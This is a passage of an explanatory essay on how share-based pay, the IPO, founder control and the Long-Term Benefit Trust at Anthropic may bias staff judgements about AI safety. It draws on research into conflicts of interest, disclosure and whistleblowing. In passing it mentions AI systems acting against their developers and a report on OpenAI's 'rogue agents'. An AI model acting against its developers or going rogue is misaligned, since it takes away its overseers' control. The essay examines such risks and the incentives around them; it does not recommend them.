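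Participants who were told about the bias beforehand expected their opponents to be biased but barely corrected their own guesses. Having people list the weaknesses of their own case worked far better, cutting the failure rate of negotiations from 35% to 4%. An AI company could use this method by requiring anyone who recommends a release to write out the best case against it.

Safety testers are supposed to be neutral, so auditors, who check a company's accounts on behalf of people outside it, are a closer comparison than the opposing sides in a lawsuit. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, participants played the buyer or seller of a business, or an auditor working for one of them. The auditors gave a public valuation and a private one, and the experimenters rewarded accuracy in the private one. Even the private valuations favoured the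 client, so the auditors had probably come to believe what they were saying.

An earlier article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), indicates the size of the effect. It reports that auditors for the seller privately valued the business about 30% higher than auditors for the buyer did. In another test, 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor.

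These results are evidence against the view that honesty and professional training are enough to prevent bias, but they don't show that shares are the main problem. In the auditing experiment, participants earned money for accurate private valuations, and only their relationship with the client gave them a reason to be biased. If playing a company's auditor for an hour can bias someone, then working at a company for years, among friends who believe in it, could bias a tester who is paid entirely in cash.

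An Anthropic employee made a similar point in reply to Carlsmith's post. The employee admitted to being biased by colleagues, a secure and prestigious job, and the wish not to hurt people's feelings, but felt sure that the value of their shares contributed only a "tiny tiny fraction" by comparison. The employee could not recall ever thinking about that value when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. Another reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them.

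That answer is fair, and the employee's report is weak evidence, because the participants in the experiments would presumably have denied being biased too. But the critics can't show that the shares matter more than the friendships, because no experiment has compared the two at an AI company. The cash proposal on LessWrong would remove one source of bias and leave others, including the fear of losing a high salary. Carlsmith mentions that fear as a reason even staff without shares might avoid making trouble.

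### Why disclosure may not help

Conflicts of interest are commonly remedied by disclosing them. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' holdings in detail, and readers of a safety report by its staff can know that most of the authors own shares. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether this kind of knowledge protects people.

In the experiment, participants estimated the value of a jar of coins seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a closer look suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

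| What the adviser gained from | Average suggestion by advisers | Average estimate by participants |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high estimate, kept secret | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosing the conflict made the advice worse. Advisers raised their suggestions by another $4 when participants knew about the conflict, perhaps because they expected participants to discount the advice or felt that a warning made exaggeration fair. Participants discounted the advice too little, and their estimates were $1.33 higher than when they didn't know about the conflict.

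This finding probably carries over only in part. The advisers were strangers who would never meet the participants again. A safety tester has a reputation to lose, and outside organizations such as METR may find what the tester missed. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) also found that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest tended to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore work better for employees who can sell or give away their shares than for those who must hold them.

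The difficulty of knowing how much to discount a judgement does carry over. If an Anthropic tester who holds $10m in shares judges a model safe, a reader who knows about the holding cannot tell whether the tester would have judged differently without it.

### Silence

Being paid in shares could also discourage people from reporting a problem they have recognized. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) looked for this effect at several hundred US companies accused of misreporting their finances. It compared the stock options these companies gave ordinary employees with those at similar companies and with their own grants in other years.

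The companies gave ordinary staff more options while they were misreporting. Misreporting companies that granted more options were also less likely to face whistleblower allegations. Call and colleagues interpret this as evidence that options discourage employees from reporting fraud, since exposing it would destroy the value of their own options.

The study can't rule out other explanations. A company that inflates its profits looks as though it is growing fast, and fast-growing companies tend to hire people and pay them in options. Those employees may also be happier and less inclined to complain. Still, the pattern is consistent with share pay discouraging whistleblowing, and other research suggests that money affects whether employees speak up. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed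 41% of the cases in health care, where the law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries.

Some Anthropic staff do speak publicly about AI risk in general. Evan Hubinger, who managed Benton at Anthropic, said publicly while working there that he puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. A reader of Carlsmith's post pointed out that several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Carlsmith negotiated the right to publish his views on AI without Anthropic's approval, except when he writes about his own work there.

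But share pay would be more likely to suppress an employee's report that the company had ignored a dangerous result two weeks before a launch than a warning that superintelligence could be catastrophic. A shareholder loses little by giving such a warning, and cynics often say that it is good for business because it makes the product sound powerful. The exception in Carlsmith's agreement covers his own work, the subject on which he has the most private information.

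Coxon's post describes a milder form of silence, in which many executives and senior researchers speak moderately to the press but express fear in private. Anthropic's share filing fits this pattern. Mowshowitz found that it mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and makes the company sound as normal as possible. Legal caution and the wish to seem sensible could explain much of this, even if staff shareholdings played no part.

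Holding shares can make an employee's warning more persuasive to colleagues. One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's post imagined an employee telling colleagues that a delay would be bad for everyone's equity, including the speaker's, but that they had to do what was right. Colleagues could hardly accuse the speaker of not understanding the cost. The same participant thought the public would find a speaker without shares more convincing, because outsiders struggle to tell what is in a company's interest.

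### The loss of people who object

Vesting makes it expensive for employees who disagree with Anthropic's direction to leave rather than stay and argue. The engineer in the earlier example, who joined in March 2025 with a grant worth $561,000, would have forfeited $5.2m in unvested shares by resigning on the day of the listing.

The cost of leaving could change the staff in two ways. Some objectors will stay for the money and argue less than they would like to. Others will leave anyway, probably those who care least about money or most about the danger. Each such resignation leaves the remaining staff, on average, slightly more comfortable with the company's course. Bengio's appeal would speed this up if it succeeded, because he asks the people who put safety first to leave.

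Money seems not to have held Coxon back, although he may have given up only a modest amount in the short run. On a four-year schedule, only about an eighth of his grant would have vested at six months. Axios noted that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably vested already. Two or three resignations are too few to show what typical objectors do, and nobody can count the people who stayed because of their shares.

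Wealth also makes it easier to leave. Palazzolo raised the question in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the morning of the listing. An employee who has $10m in vested shares and can sell them no longer needs the job, and can resign on principle or risk dismissal by speaking up. On this view, unvested shares make employees less independent, but the money from selling vested shares makes them more so. With about a billion restricted units still unvested on the day of the listing, many of Anthropic's staff were in both positions at once.

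### One employee barely moves the price

Economists have long doubted that shares do much to motivate ordinary employees. At the listing price, someone with $10m in Anthropic shares owned about 0.0009% of the company. If their work added $1bn to its value, they would gain about $9,000, and other shareholders would gain the rest. They would therefore have a financial reason to let others do the extra work, which economists call the free-rider problem. By the same reasoning, an engineer who works a little more cautiously loses almost nothing on their shares.

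In *Incentives, Targeting, and Firm Performance*, Hochberg and Lindsey (2010) nonetheless found that companies went on to perform better when employees below executive level had stronger incentives from stock options. They used statistical methods meant to separate the effect of the options from the tendency of successful companies to grant more of them. The effect came mainly from companies with fewer employees, more room to grow and broad option grants.

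Hochberg and Lindsey's finding counts against the critics in one respect, because it suggests that broad share ownership makes companies work better. They think employees who own options cooperate more and monitor each other, which at Anthropic could mean that a colleague catches a careless safety test. But the finding also weakens the free-rider objection, since ordinary employees seem to respond to a share price that none of them can move much alone. Colleagues who monitor each other might also pressure the person whose tests are delaying a launch.

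The free-rider argument is also weaker for some employees than for others. A tester whose report could delay a model by six months, or a manager who decides what to do with that report, might move the share price by several per cent. If the price fell by 5.5%, a tester with $10m in shares would lose $550,000. Staff can also move the price by acting together, as OpenAI's employees could have done when most of them threatened to leave in 2023.

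A financial stake can bias people's judgement even when they have no influence over the outcome. In the lawsuit experiments, plaintiffs guessed high even though the judge's award was already fixed. An Anthropic engineer with shares but no say over releases can likewise find it easier to believe that the next model will be safe, and may pass that confidence on to colleagues who do have a say. The free-rider problem is therefore a good objection to the idea that most staff deliberately protect the share price, but a poor objection to the idea that owning shares affects what they believe.

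### What carries over to an AI company

The experiments used small sums and assigned people their roles at random. Anthropic's employees have much more at stake, which might strengthen the bias or make them more careful to guard against it. They also chose their employer, many because they were already worried about AI. A person who spent years studying AI risk before there was money in it may resist the bias better than a student who has just been assigned the role of plaintiff.

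On the other hand, an AI tester's judgment is subject to fewer checks than an auditor's. Accounting has detailed rules, and a false balance sheet is usually discovered. Nobody has an agreed standard for how safe a very capable model must be, and a model that causes no disaster in its first year may have been safe or merely lucky. Babcock and Loewenstein's participants were biased even about a number that already existed, and Anthropic's staff have more room for wishful thinking because they have to judge the probability of events that have never happened.

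The comparison with fraud is also limited because shareholders have a financial reason to prevent a serious AI disaster, which would probably make Anthropic's shares worthless. With fraud, an employee may gain by staying silent and selling their shares before exposure lowers the price.

That reason is real but too weak. Suppose again that an employee has $10m in shares, that a six-month delay would cost them $550,000, and that a disaster would make the shares worthless. If the delay reduced the chance of disaster from 3% to 1%, it would save them $200,000 on average, so an employee who thought only about their shares would oppose it. They would break even only if the delay lowered the risk by at least 5.5 percentage points. For everyone else, a two-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe would be worth far more than a six-month wait.

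The worst disasters would also kill the shareholders, which should matter more to them than the share price. One reader of Carlsmith's post objected that anyone who cares more about money than human survival was the wrong person for the job. Another replied that it will seldom be obvious that survival is at stake, or that any particular action would help, and that "even honorable humans tend to be vulnerable to rationalization amidst such ambiguity". A tester is more likely to get an odd result shortly before a launch and have to decide whether it justifies a delay, when the fault may be in the test.

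## The view that mission, hiring and governance keep the money in check

Most people who defend Anthropic's share pay accept that money can bias judgement, but argue that Anthropic hires people who care more about how AI turns out than about their shares, and that its rules let trustees with no shares choose most of the board. Some add that not offering shares would be worse, because researchers Anthropic could then not afford would go to less careful companies.

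### Amodei's essay and the staff's own accounts

Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, the January 2026 essay in which he announced the founders' pledge, is mainly about the ways powerful AI could go wrong, from systems that act against their developers to governments that use AI to seize power. It discusses private fortunes only in its section on the economy, where Amodei compares the present with the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century. In Fore's summary of the comparison, John D. Rockefeller's fortune peaked at about 2% of the US economy, which would be roughly $600bn today, and Elon Musk has already passed that.

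Amodei admires Rockefeller's sense that he owed something back. He writes that people at the front of the AI boom "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power". Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, quotes him as saying he is sad that many rich people in technology now think philanthropy is bound to be fraudulent or useless.

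Other passages in the essay support the critics. Amodei calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization will struggle to restrain it at all, and he counts AI companies among the actors whose power needs watching. So he agrees with the critics that money on this scale distorts decisions about AI, but disagrees about whether particular people and institutions can resist it.

Staff who have explained publicly why they joined mostly talk about safety. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 complaining that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and moved to Anthropic within weeks. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, followed that August, saying he wanted to concentrate on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. (He left again about six months later.)

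Ben Mann, who has been at Anthropic since its founding, gave the best-known version of this view in a podcast interview in July 2025. Meta was then offering some AI researchers packages reportedly worth $100m or more. Mann said that colleagues who received such offers found them easy to refuse, because the best they could hope for at Meta was to make money, while at Anthropic they might affect the future of humanity.

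These accounts are evidence about the people who gave them, but not necessarily about other employees, because those who joined for the money have little reason to say so on a podcast.

### Why a safety-focused company would pay so much

Anthropic told investors in its share filing that competition for qualified staff is exceptionally intense. Kanchwala's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* lists base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for its staff software engineers. A company that paid much less might keep its most committed researchers but would lose many others to OpenAI, Google or Meta. If those companies are less careful, these departures would make AI more dangerous and leave Anthropic with fewer people to study the danger.

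This is a good argument for high pay but a weaker one for pay in shares, since cash would attract people too. The best reason for using shares is that a young company has little cash to spare. Replacing share grants with even $1m a year in cash for each of 5,300 employees would cost $5.3bn, about 70% of Anthropic's adjusted operating profit at its third-quarter rate.

But the proposal on LessWrong was to pay cash instead of shares only to the people who evaluate risk. If there were 200 of them and each received an extra $2m a year, that would cost $400m, about 5% of the same profit, which Anthropic could afford. Competition for talent doesn't explain why the people who test models for danger must own shares, even if it explains why most of the staff do.

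### How Anthropic hires and keeps people

Anthropic interviews candidates about its culture as well as their skills. Kanchwala cites an Axios report that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. In an unverified post on the workplace forum Blind, one anonymous candidate said they would not be happy.

The question is a good one because it describes the exact case in which shares and safety conflict. But candidates can easily prepare for it now that the press has published it. Even sincere candidates can only predict how they would feel about losing money they don't yet have, and they may feel quite different about losing $10m they have owned for five years.

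Pay at Anthropic is less negotiable than at many rivals. Amodei said on the Big Technology podcast in July 2025 that the company assigns each new employee a level, which determines their pay, and doesn't bargain over it. When Meta approached his staff that summer, he told them that Anthropic would not break its principles of fairness to answer individual offers. He saw no reason to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Mark Zuckerberg had happened to pick their name. He thought Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", meaning commitment to the mission. He also said that Meta had lured away far fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies.

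Retention figures from that period are consistent with his view. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in its *State of Talent Report* for 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as from Anthropic to OpenAI.

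These numbers are weak evidence. SignalFire compiled them from public career profiles, which people update late or not at all. The two-year figure covers people who joined by early 2023, when Anthropic had a few hundred employees at most. Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind on that figure is only two percentage points.

Staying also turned out to be lucrative. An employee who refused Meta in the summer of 2025 and held $10m of Anthropic shares at that September's price had about $59m by the listing. Probably few expected that much, but staff could see how fast the company was growing, and anyone who left would have forfeited their unvested shares. These employees preferred Anthropic to a very large sum from Meta, but their refusals don't show how much of that preference was for the mission and how much was for the shares.

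Amodei seems less confident about recent recruits than he was in 2025. He reportedly worries that sudden wealth could distract staff and that newer employees may be joining for the wrong reasons.

### What economists know about workers who believe in a mission

Economists have studied this kind of hiring for two decades, mostly in health care, charities and government. Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak set out a widely used model in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). A worker chooses an effort *e*, which equals the probability that a project succeeds and reduces the worker's payoff by *e*²/2. If the project succeeds, the employer gains π and pays a bonus *b*, and a worker who believes in the project also gets satisfaction worth θ.

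The worker adds effort until the burden of a little more equals the benefit, which gives *e* = *b* + θ. The employer keeps π − *b* when the project succeeds, and so chooses the bonus that maximizes (*b* + θ)(π − *b*). That bonus is (π − θ)/2. If π is 1, a worker who doesn't care about the mission receives a bonus of 0.5 and succeeds half the time. A worker with θ of 0.4 succeeds 70% of the time with a bonus of only 0.3, so the employer pays less on average.

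Competition raises bonuses, but the employer can still pay committed workers a smaller bonus than uncommitted ones. If a rival's offer is worth *u* to the worker, the employer must raise the bonus until (*b* + θ)²/2 equals *u*, so the bonus becomes √(2*u*) − θ. When *u* is 0.32, the uncommitted worker needs a bonus of 0.8 and the committed one needs 0.4. On this model, Anthropic can decline to match Meta's offers and still keep its staff, as long as they value the mission enough to make up the difference.

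Vanessa Burbano measured something close to θ in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016). She advertised short jobs on two online marketplaces and told randomly chosen workers about the employer's social responsibility. Those workers asked for 44% less money for the same job in one experiment and 12% less in the other. The jobs were small and temporary, so the percentages won't carry over to a research career, but the workers were bidding for real pay rather than answering a survey.

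Erika Deserranno's *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019) is more troubling for Anthropic. The charity BRAC was recruiting health promoters in Ugandan villages, where the job was new and its earnings would vary. Deserranno had recruiters quote the low, middle or high end of the likely earnings, depending on the village. The higher figures attracted more applicants, but they also made people think the job did less good for the community, and they put off those who cared most about helping. Recruits of that kind later stayed longer and performed better, so BRAC lost some good candidates by advertising the higher earnings.

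Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues found a more encouraging result in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020). When the Zambian government was hiring health workers for rural areas, its recruitment posters emphasized career prospects in some districts and service to the community in others. Everyone hired then worked under the same conditions, so any later difference came from who had applied and who had been hired.

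The career posters attracted less prosocial applicants on average, as they had in Uganda. But the less prosocial applicants were mostly the less able ones, and the selection panels rejected them. The people hired through the career posters were more able than the other recruits and just as prosocial. They visited more households, and child malnutrition fell by 25% more in the areas they served.

The results of the two trials differ less than they seem to. In both, the prospect of personal gain attracted people who cared less about the work. The Zambian panels had enough good applicants to choose from and could judge the qualities that mattered. Anthropic has enough applicants too, but it is less clear that its interviewers can tell who would put safety before a fortune, because almost no candidate has had to make that choice.

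Neither trial tested what happens when people become rich after they are hired. The research helps predict who will apply to Anthropic, but it doesn't show how $10m affects a sincere person who joined five years ago.

### Whether selection can hold at 5,300 people

Most of Anthropic's staff joined after 2024, when the company was already famous and its shares were already valuable. An interview that worked well for early applicants may work badly for later ones, even with equally skilled interviewers, because the people applying have changed.

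Suppose, using invented percentages, that 30% of applicants would accept losing their shares for the sake of safety, and that the interview passes 80% of these committed applicants and 30% of everyone else. About 53% of the people who pass are then committed. If news about Anthropic's millionaires attracts so many other applicants that only 5% are committed, the same interview yields a group that is about 12% committed. To get back to 53%, the interviewers would have to reject 96% of the uncommitted applicants, up from 70%. No realistic interview about character could improve that much.

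The result is better if Anthropic uses the larger number of applicants to be more selective, as the Zambian panels did. The number of committed applicants has probably risen too, since far more people now worry about AI. But a company that doubles in size every year or so needs many engineers quickly, and few of them will work on safety. A manager with an urgent vacancy may be reluctant to reject an excellent programmer over a lukewarm answer about the mission.

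The employees with the largest fortunes are the least likely to have joined for the money. Those who joined in 2021 or 2022 chose a small company with an uncertain future, and many could have earned more elsewhere. The typical recruit of 2026 has a smaller stake and a less certain motive. The employees whose wealth most worries critics are therefore the ones most strongly selected for commitment to the mission. This counts in Anthropic's favour, although it concerns what those employees wanted before they were rich.

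The listing may also make the shares less attractive to people who mainly want to get rich. A grant from March 2025 had grown 14.8-fold by the listing. For a new grant to grow as much, Anthropic's share price would have to reach about $1,200. Someone who wants to get very rich very fast now has better odds at a start-up. But listed shares are almost as good as cash once they vest, which makes them attractive to people who would never have taken a risk on a private company.

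### Trustees with nothing to gain

The Long-Term Benefit Trust addresses the problem without relying on anyone to be indifferent to money, because its trustees would lose no money if they concluded that a model's release should be delayed.

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees serving in October 2026, when the fifth seat was empty. Neil Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the board. Zinner reports that they serve one-year terms, renewable without limit.

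Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four trustees has made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024. In September 2026 he joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

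The trustees' independence is limited because a trustee who can't interpret a model's test results must depend on people who can, and nearly all of those people at Anthropic own shares. If their wealth has made the staff slightly too optimistic, their briefings to the trustees will be too. Outside evaluators with direct access to the models would reduce this dependence, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as committing Anthropic to having some such evaluators.

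The trustees' legal powers are also indirect. They elect directors and give advice, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic expressly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous loops (2026), adds that before the listing Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, presumably so that the trust's directors could try to prevent them.

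Even the trust's majority on the board has been fragile. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that its appointees first became a majority in April 2026. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October. By loops' count, that left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including both Amodeis. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could normally break a tie. The trust therefore went at least four months without the majority it was entitled to, though it could have restored it by filling the seat.

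It is unclear who would decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, as saying he had not seen "any explicit mandate" that management must defer to the board on such a release. Frazier also called the trust "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders helped to choose the first trustees.

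OpenAI has a more explicit rule. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee of its nonprofit parent can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. But legal authority may not be enough. OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned four days later after staff revolted and investors applied pressure.

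### How the founders can give away wealth and keep power

The founders' 50.1% of the general shareholder vote comes from a single share, called Class F, which has no claim on profits. Issuing more stock can't dilute its vote. Ordinary shareholders hold the other 49.9%, and Anthropic warns them in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

Anthropic's seven founders can give away up to 98% of their own stock and still keep a say in the company. If they all gave that much, they would lose almost all of their claim on its profits but keep their control.

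| | Founders' combined claim on profits (counting promised shares) | Founders' part of the general vote |
|---|---|---|
| After the offering | about 9% | at least 50.1% |
| After giving away 80%, as pledged | about 1.9% | at least 50.1% |
| After giving away 98% | about 0.2% | at least 50.1% |

Corporate law specialists usually regard control with little ownership as a danger. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019) that people who control a company while owning little of it bear only a small part of the cost of their decisions, and so may run it for their own benefit. For anyone worried about scaling, the same arrangement is an advantage, because a founder with few shares could delay a model for a year and lose comparatively little, and outside investors could not vote the founder down.

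The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes the plan as a way to protect against outside shareholders, and reports that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. Amodei wrote in January that people in his position should be willing to give away their wealth and their power. By November the founders had promised to give away most of their wealth and had acquired a majority of the general vote.

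The arrangement will probably last a long time. Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share lapses only after the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, adds that each founder can name successors in order of preference and keep the names confidential. Investors and the public therefore can't know who might later help control the company or how many shares those people would own.

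A majority of the founders must also agree on how to vote, or the Class F share follows the split among Class A holders. Three founders who wanted to slow down out of caution could not outvote the other four. If some abstained and neither side had a majority, the decision would in effect pass to investors, who have the clearest interest in a high share price.

The votes on donated shares can also stay with the donor's side. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) found from documents attached to the IPO filing that Dario Amodei votes shares belonging to two charities, though the charities get the money if the price rises.

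The pledge can still be sincere. The founders could reasonably think that Anthropic would be less careful if investors controlled it, and that giving away the votes would betray the mission. But then everyone else has to rely on the founders' judgement, which the trust was supposed to make less necessary. Pledging to give away money answers the charge of greed, but not the separate worry that seven people may be mistaken and hard to overrule.

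The controlling group is narrow enough to exclude Mann. He co-leads the company's experimental division, and a spokesperson said it was still fair to call him a co-founder, but he has no part in the Class F vote. Dina notes that the prospectus also leaves him out when it refers to co-founders elsewhere, so Anthropic's account of the 80% pledge apparently does not cover him either.

### Votes for the staff

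Holders of the employees' Class E stock can vote only on what Popular AI calls "specified protections", but according to Mowshowitz's reading, they can join the founders to overrule the trust.

Before the listing, different people had the power to overrule the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust, under terms the company had not published. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could still terminate it. Critics feared that big investors such as Amazon and Google would use this power if the trust ever cost them money.

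Putting employees in that position has clear advantages. They know far more about the models than investors do, and many of them chose Anthropic because of its mission. A founder who wanted to abolish the trust for commercial reasons would have to persuade them. If the trustees became careless or fell under someone's influence, employees might be the best people to notice.

The weakness of Class E is that its holders still have money at stake when they vote. The Class E share itself is worthless, but nearly everyone who holds one also holds ordinary shares, options or restricted units, and the median employee has roughly $10m of them. If the trust's directors stopped a profitable model and the founders asked the staff to help overrule the trust, the employees' own wealth would depend on the vote. At OpenAI in 2023, most of the staff sided with the chief executive against a board whose independent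 members had no shares.

Such a vote may never happen, and Stokel-Walker notes that changing Anthropic's structure requires substantial agreement from several parties. Still, trustees who know that shareholders can overrule them may hesitate to provoke a conflict.

### When the mission is itself a reason to scale

Anthropic's mission and its employees' financial interests often favour the same decisions, although the defence so far rests on the two being opposed. The mission is to develop advanced AI and to do so responsibly, and the company has always argued that a careful developer has to stay near the front of the field. An employee can therefore support a larger model purely out of conviction and become richer as a result.

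Amodei's essay makes the case for continuing. He writes that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is untenable, because if one company held back others would get there nearly as fast, and if all the democracies held back authoritarian countries would carry on. Anyone who accepts this has a moral reason to keep training models that has nothing to do with shares. (Amodei later moved some way from this position. In November 2026 he delayed the next model and called for the whole industry to slow its pace.)

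Hiring for mission makes such beliefs more common among the staff. People who think that building powerful AI is wrong do not usually apply to Anthropic, and those who come to think so there tend to leave, as Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton did. In Besley and Ghatak's model, motivated workers try harder to make the project succeed. Their commitment makes the company more effective at whatever it has decided to do, and if that is to ship a more capable AI model sooner, they will help it do so.

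Conviction can also make people less strict with themselves. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 3,000 people online for a short task and told some of them that the employer would give to charity. The number who cheated rose by 24%. List and Momeni suggest that people who feel they are already doing good allow themselves to behave worse, which psychologists call moral licensing. Cheating on a small task is very different from misjudging a model, but an employee who has pledged half their shares to charity could become less strict with themselves in a similar way.

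Defenders can fairly reply that commitment to the mission gives people a reason beyond self-preservation to stop if the evidence turns against continuing, which money does not. Some of Anthropic's staff publicly argue for restraint. Mann was among the AI company insiders who signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter to the US government, in July 2026, and other staff have signed the call for a ban on superintelligence. These people do not act as though the mission requires them to scale regardless of the consequences.

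Hiring for mission therefore protects well against deliberate self-interest, the critics' charge with the least evidence behind it, but much less well against biased judgement. An employee who sincerely believes that the world is safer with Anthropic in front has both that belief and a financial stake as reasons to find a worrying test result unconvincing, and will be aware mainly of the belief. Anthropic's interviewers ask candidates whether they could accept their shares becoming worthless if the company stopped for safety. A candidate could honestly answer yes and still, once hired, never find the evidence for stopping persuasive.

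## The view that donated shares pass the conflict on to charities

An employee who worries that owning shares will bias their judgement can give the shares away. Some critics reply that this only passes the conflict on to charities, which then gain when Anthropic's share price rises and have a reason to keep its staff happy. For a charity that hands out malaria nets, this is mostly a budgeting problem. It is more serious for groups that test Anthropic's models, criticize the company or advise governments on regulating it, since they are supposed to notice what its staff miss.

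A charity can depend on Anthropic because it owns the shares, because it expects gifts from people who own them, or because its staff are friends or former colleagues of Anthropic's staff. Selling the shares ends the charity's exposure to their price but doesn't change its expectation of gifts or its staff's personal ties.

### From an employee's shares to a charity's budget

Suppose an employee moves 100,000 shares into a donor-advised fund when the lock-up ends in May 2027. Fund sponsors usually sell listed shares soon after they arrive and reinvest the proceeds in options the donor picks from a menu. If the sponsor sells at $83, the account holds $8.3m, and a later fall in Anthropic's share price will not reduce it. Before the sale, each 10% fall from $83 would reduce the amount that eventually goes to charities by $830,000.

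The lock-up has kept most of the pledged shares at that earlier stage, and it has probably also stopped funds from selling any shares they received before the listing.

The employee can keep recommending grants for years after the sponsor has sold the last share. A charity hoping for a grant may therefore want to stay on good terms with the employee during that time.

Many donors will leave the choice of charity to a specialist. The most likely is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose money has come mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Coefficient now runs funds for areas such as AI safety and animal welfare, and seeks donors who can give more than $250,000 a year. (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.) An employee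 who gives through such a fund has little power to reward or punish a particular charity. But if hundreds of employees give this way, a few grantmakers will decide which AI safety groups grow.

### How much money charities expect

The best-known estimate comes from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, who estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff together had about $370bn intended for philanthropy. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* explains that giving away 10% of that each year would come to $37bn. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, compared the sum to four or five Gates Foundations but added that it is still less than a tenth of all US philanthropy.

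Both the assets and the spending rate are very uncertain. Ransohoff noted that annual giving could approach $100bn if valuations doubled and donors spent faster, which would require a rate of about 13.5%. If valuations halved and donors spent 5% a year, roughly the legal minimum for a private foundation, annual giving would be about $9bn. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* starts from $400bn in assets and warns that the range of outcomes is much wider than a single figure suggests, because so much depends on two volatile companies.

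The 10% rate looks optimistic for the next few years. In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation promised to grant $1bn over the following year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*). That was less than 1% of its stake in OpenAI, which had been worth about $130bn the previous autumn. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first, partly because they are busy.

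Anthropic's founders and staff would provide perhaps half of the $37bn. At the listing price, the founders' pledges are worth $112bn, and the employees' pledges and the company's match are worth about $66bn, based on TechCrunch's count of shares. Spending 10% of the total each year would provide $18bn. Even 1% of that annual spending, or $180m, would be more than three times the roughly $50m that Open Philanthropy committed to technical AI safety research in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. AI safety is a small field, so Anthropic's staff could become its largest donors without making it their main cause.

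Charities have already begun to act on these forecasts, although most Anthropic employees cannot yet give their shares away. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective global health charities, to $1bn. It said it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work", the Associated Press reports. Coefficient described the increase as a one-off surge, according to TNW, and it makes up about half of what Coefficient plans to give this year. In effect, Coefficient is spending a Facebook fortune faster because it expects donations from AI wealth.

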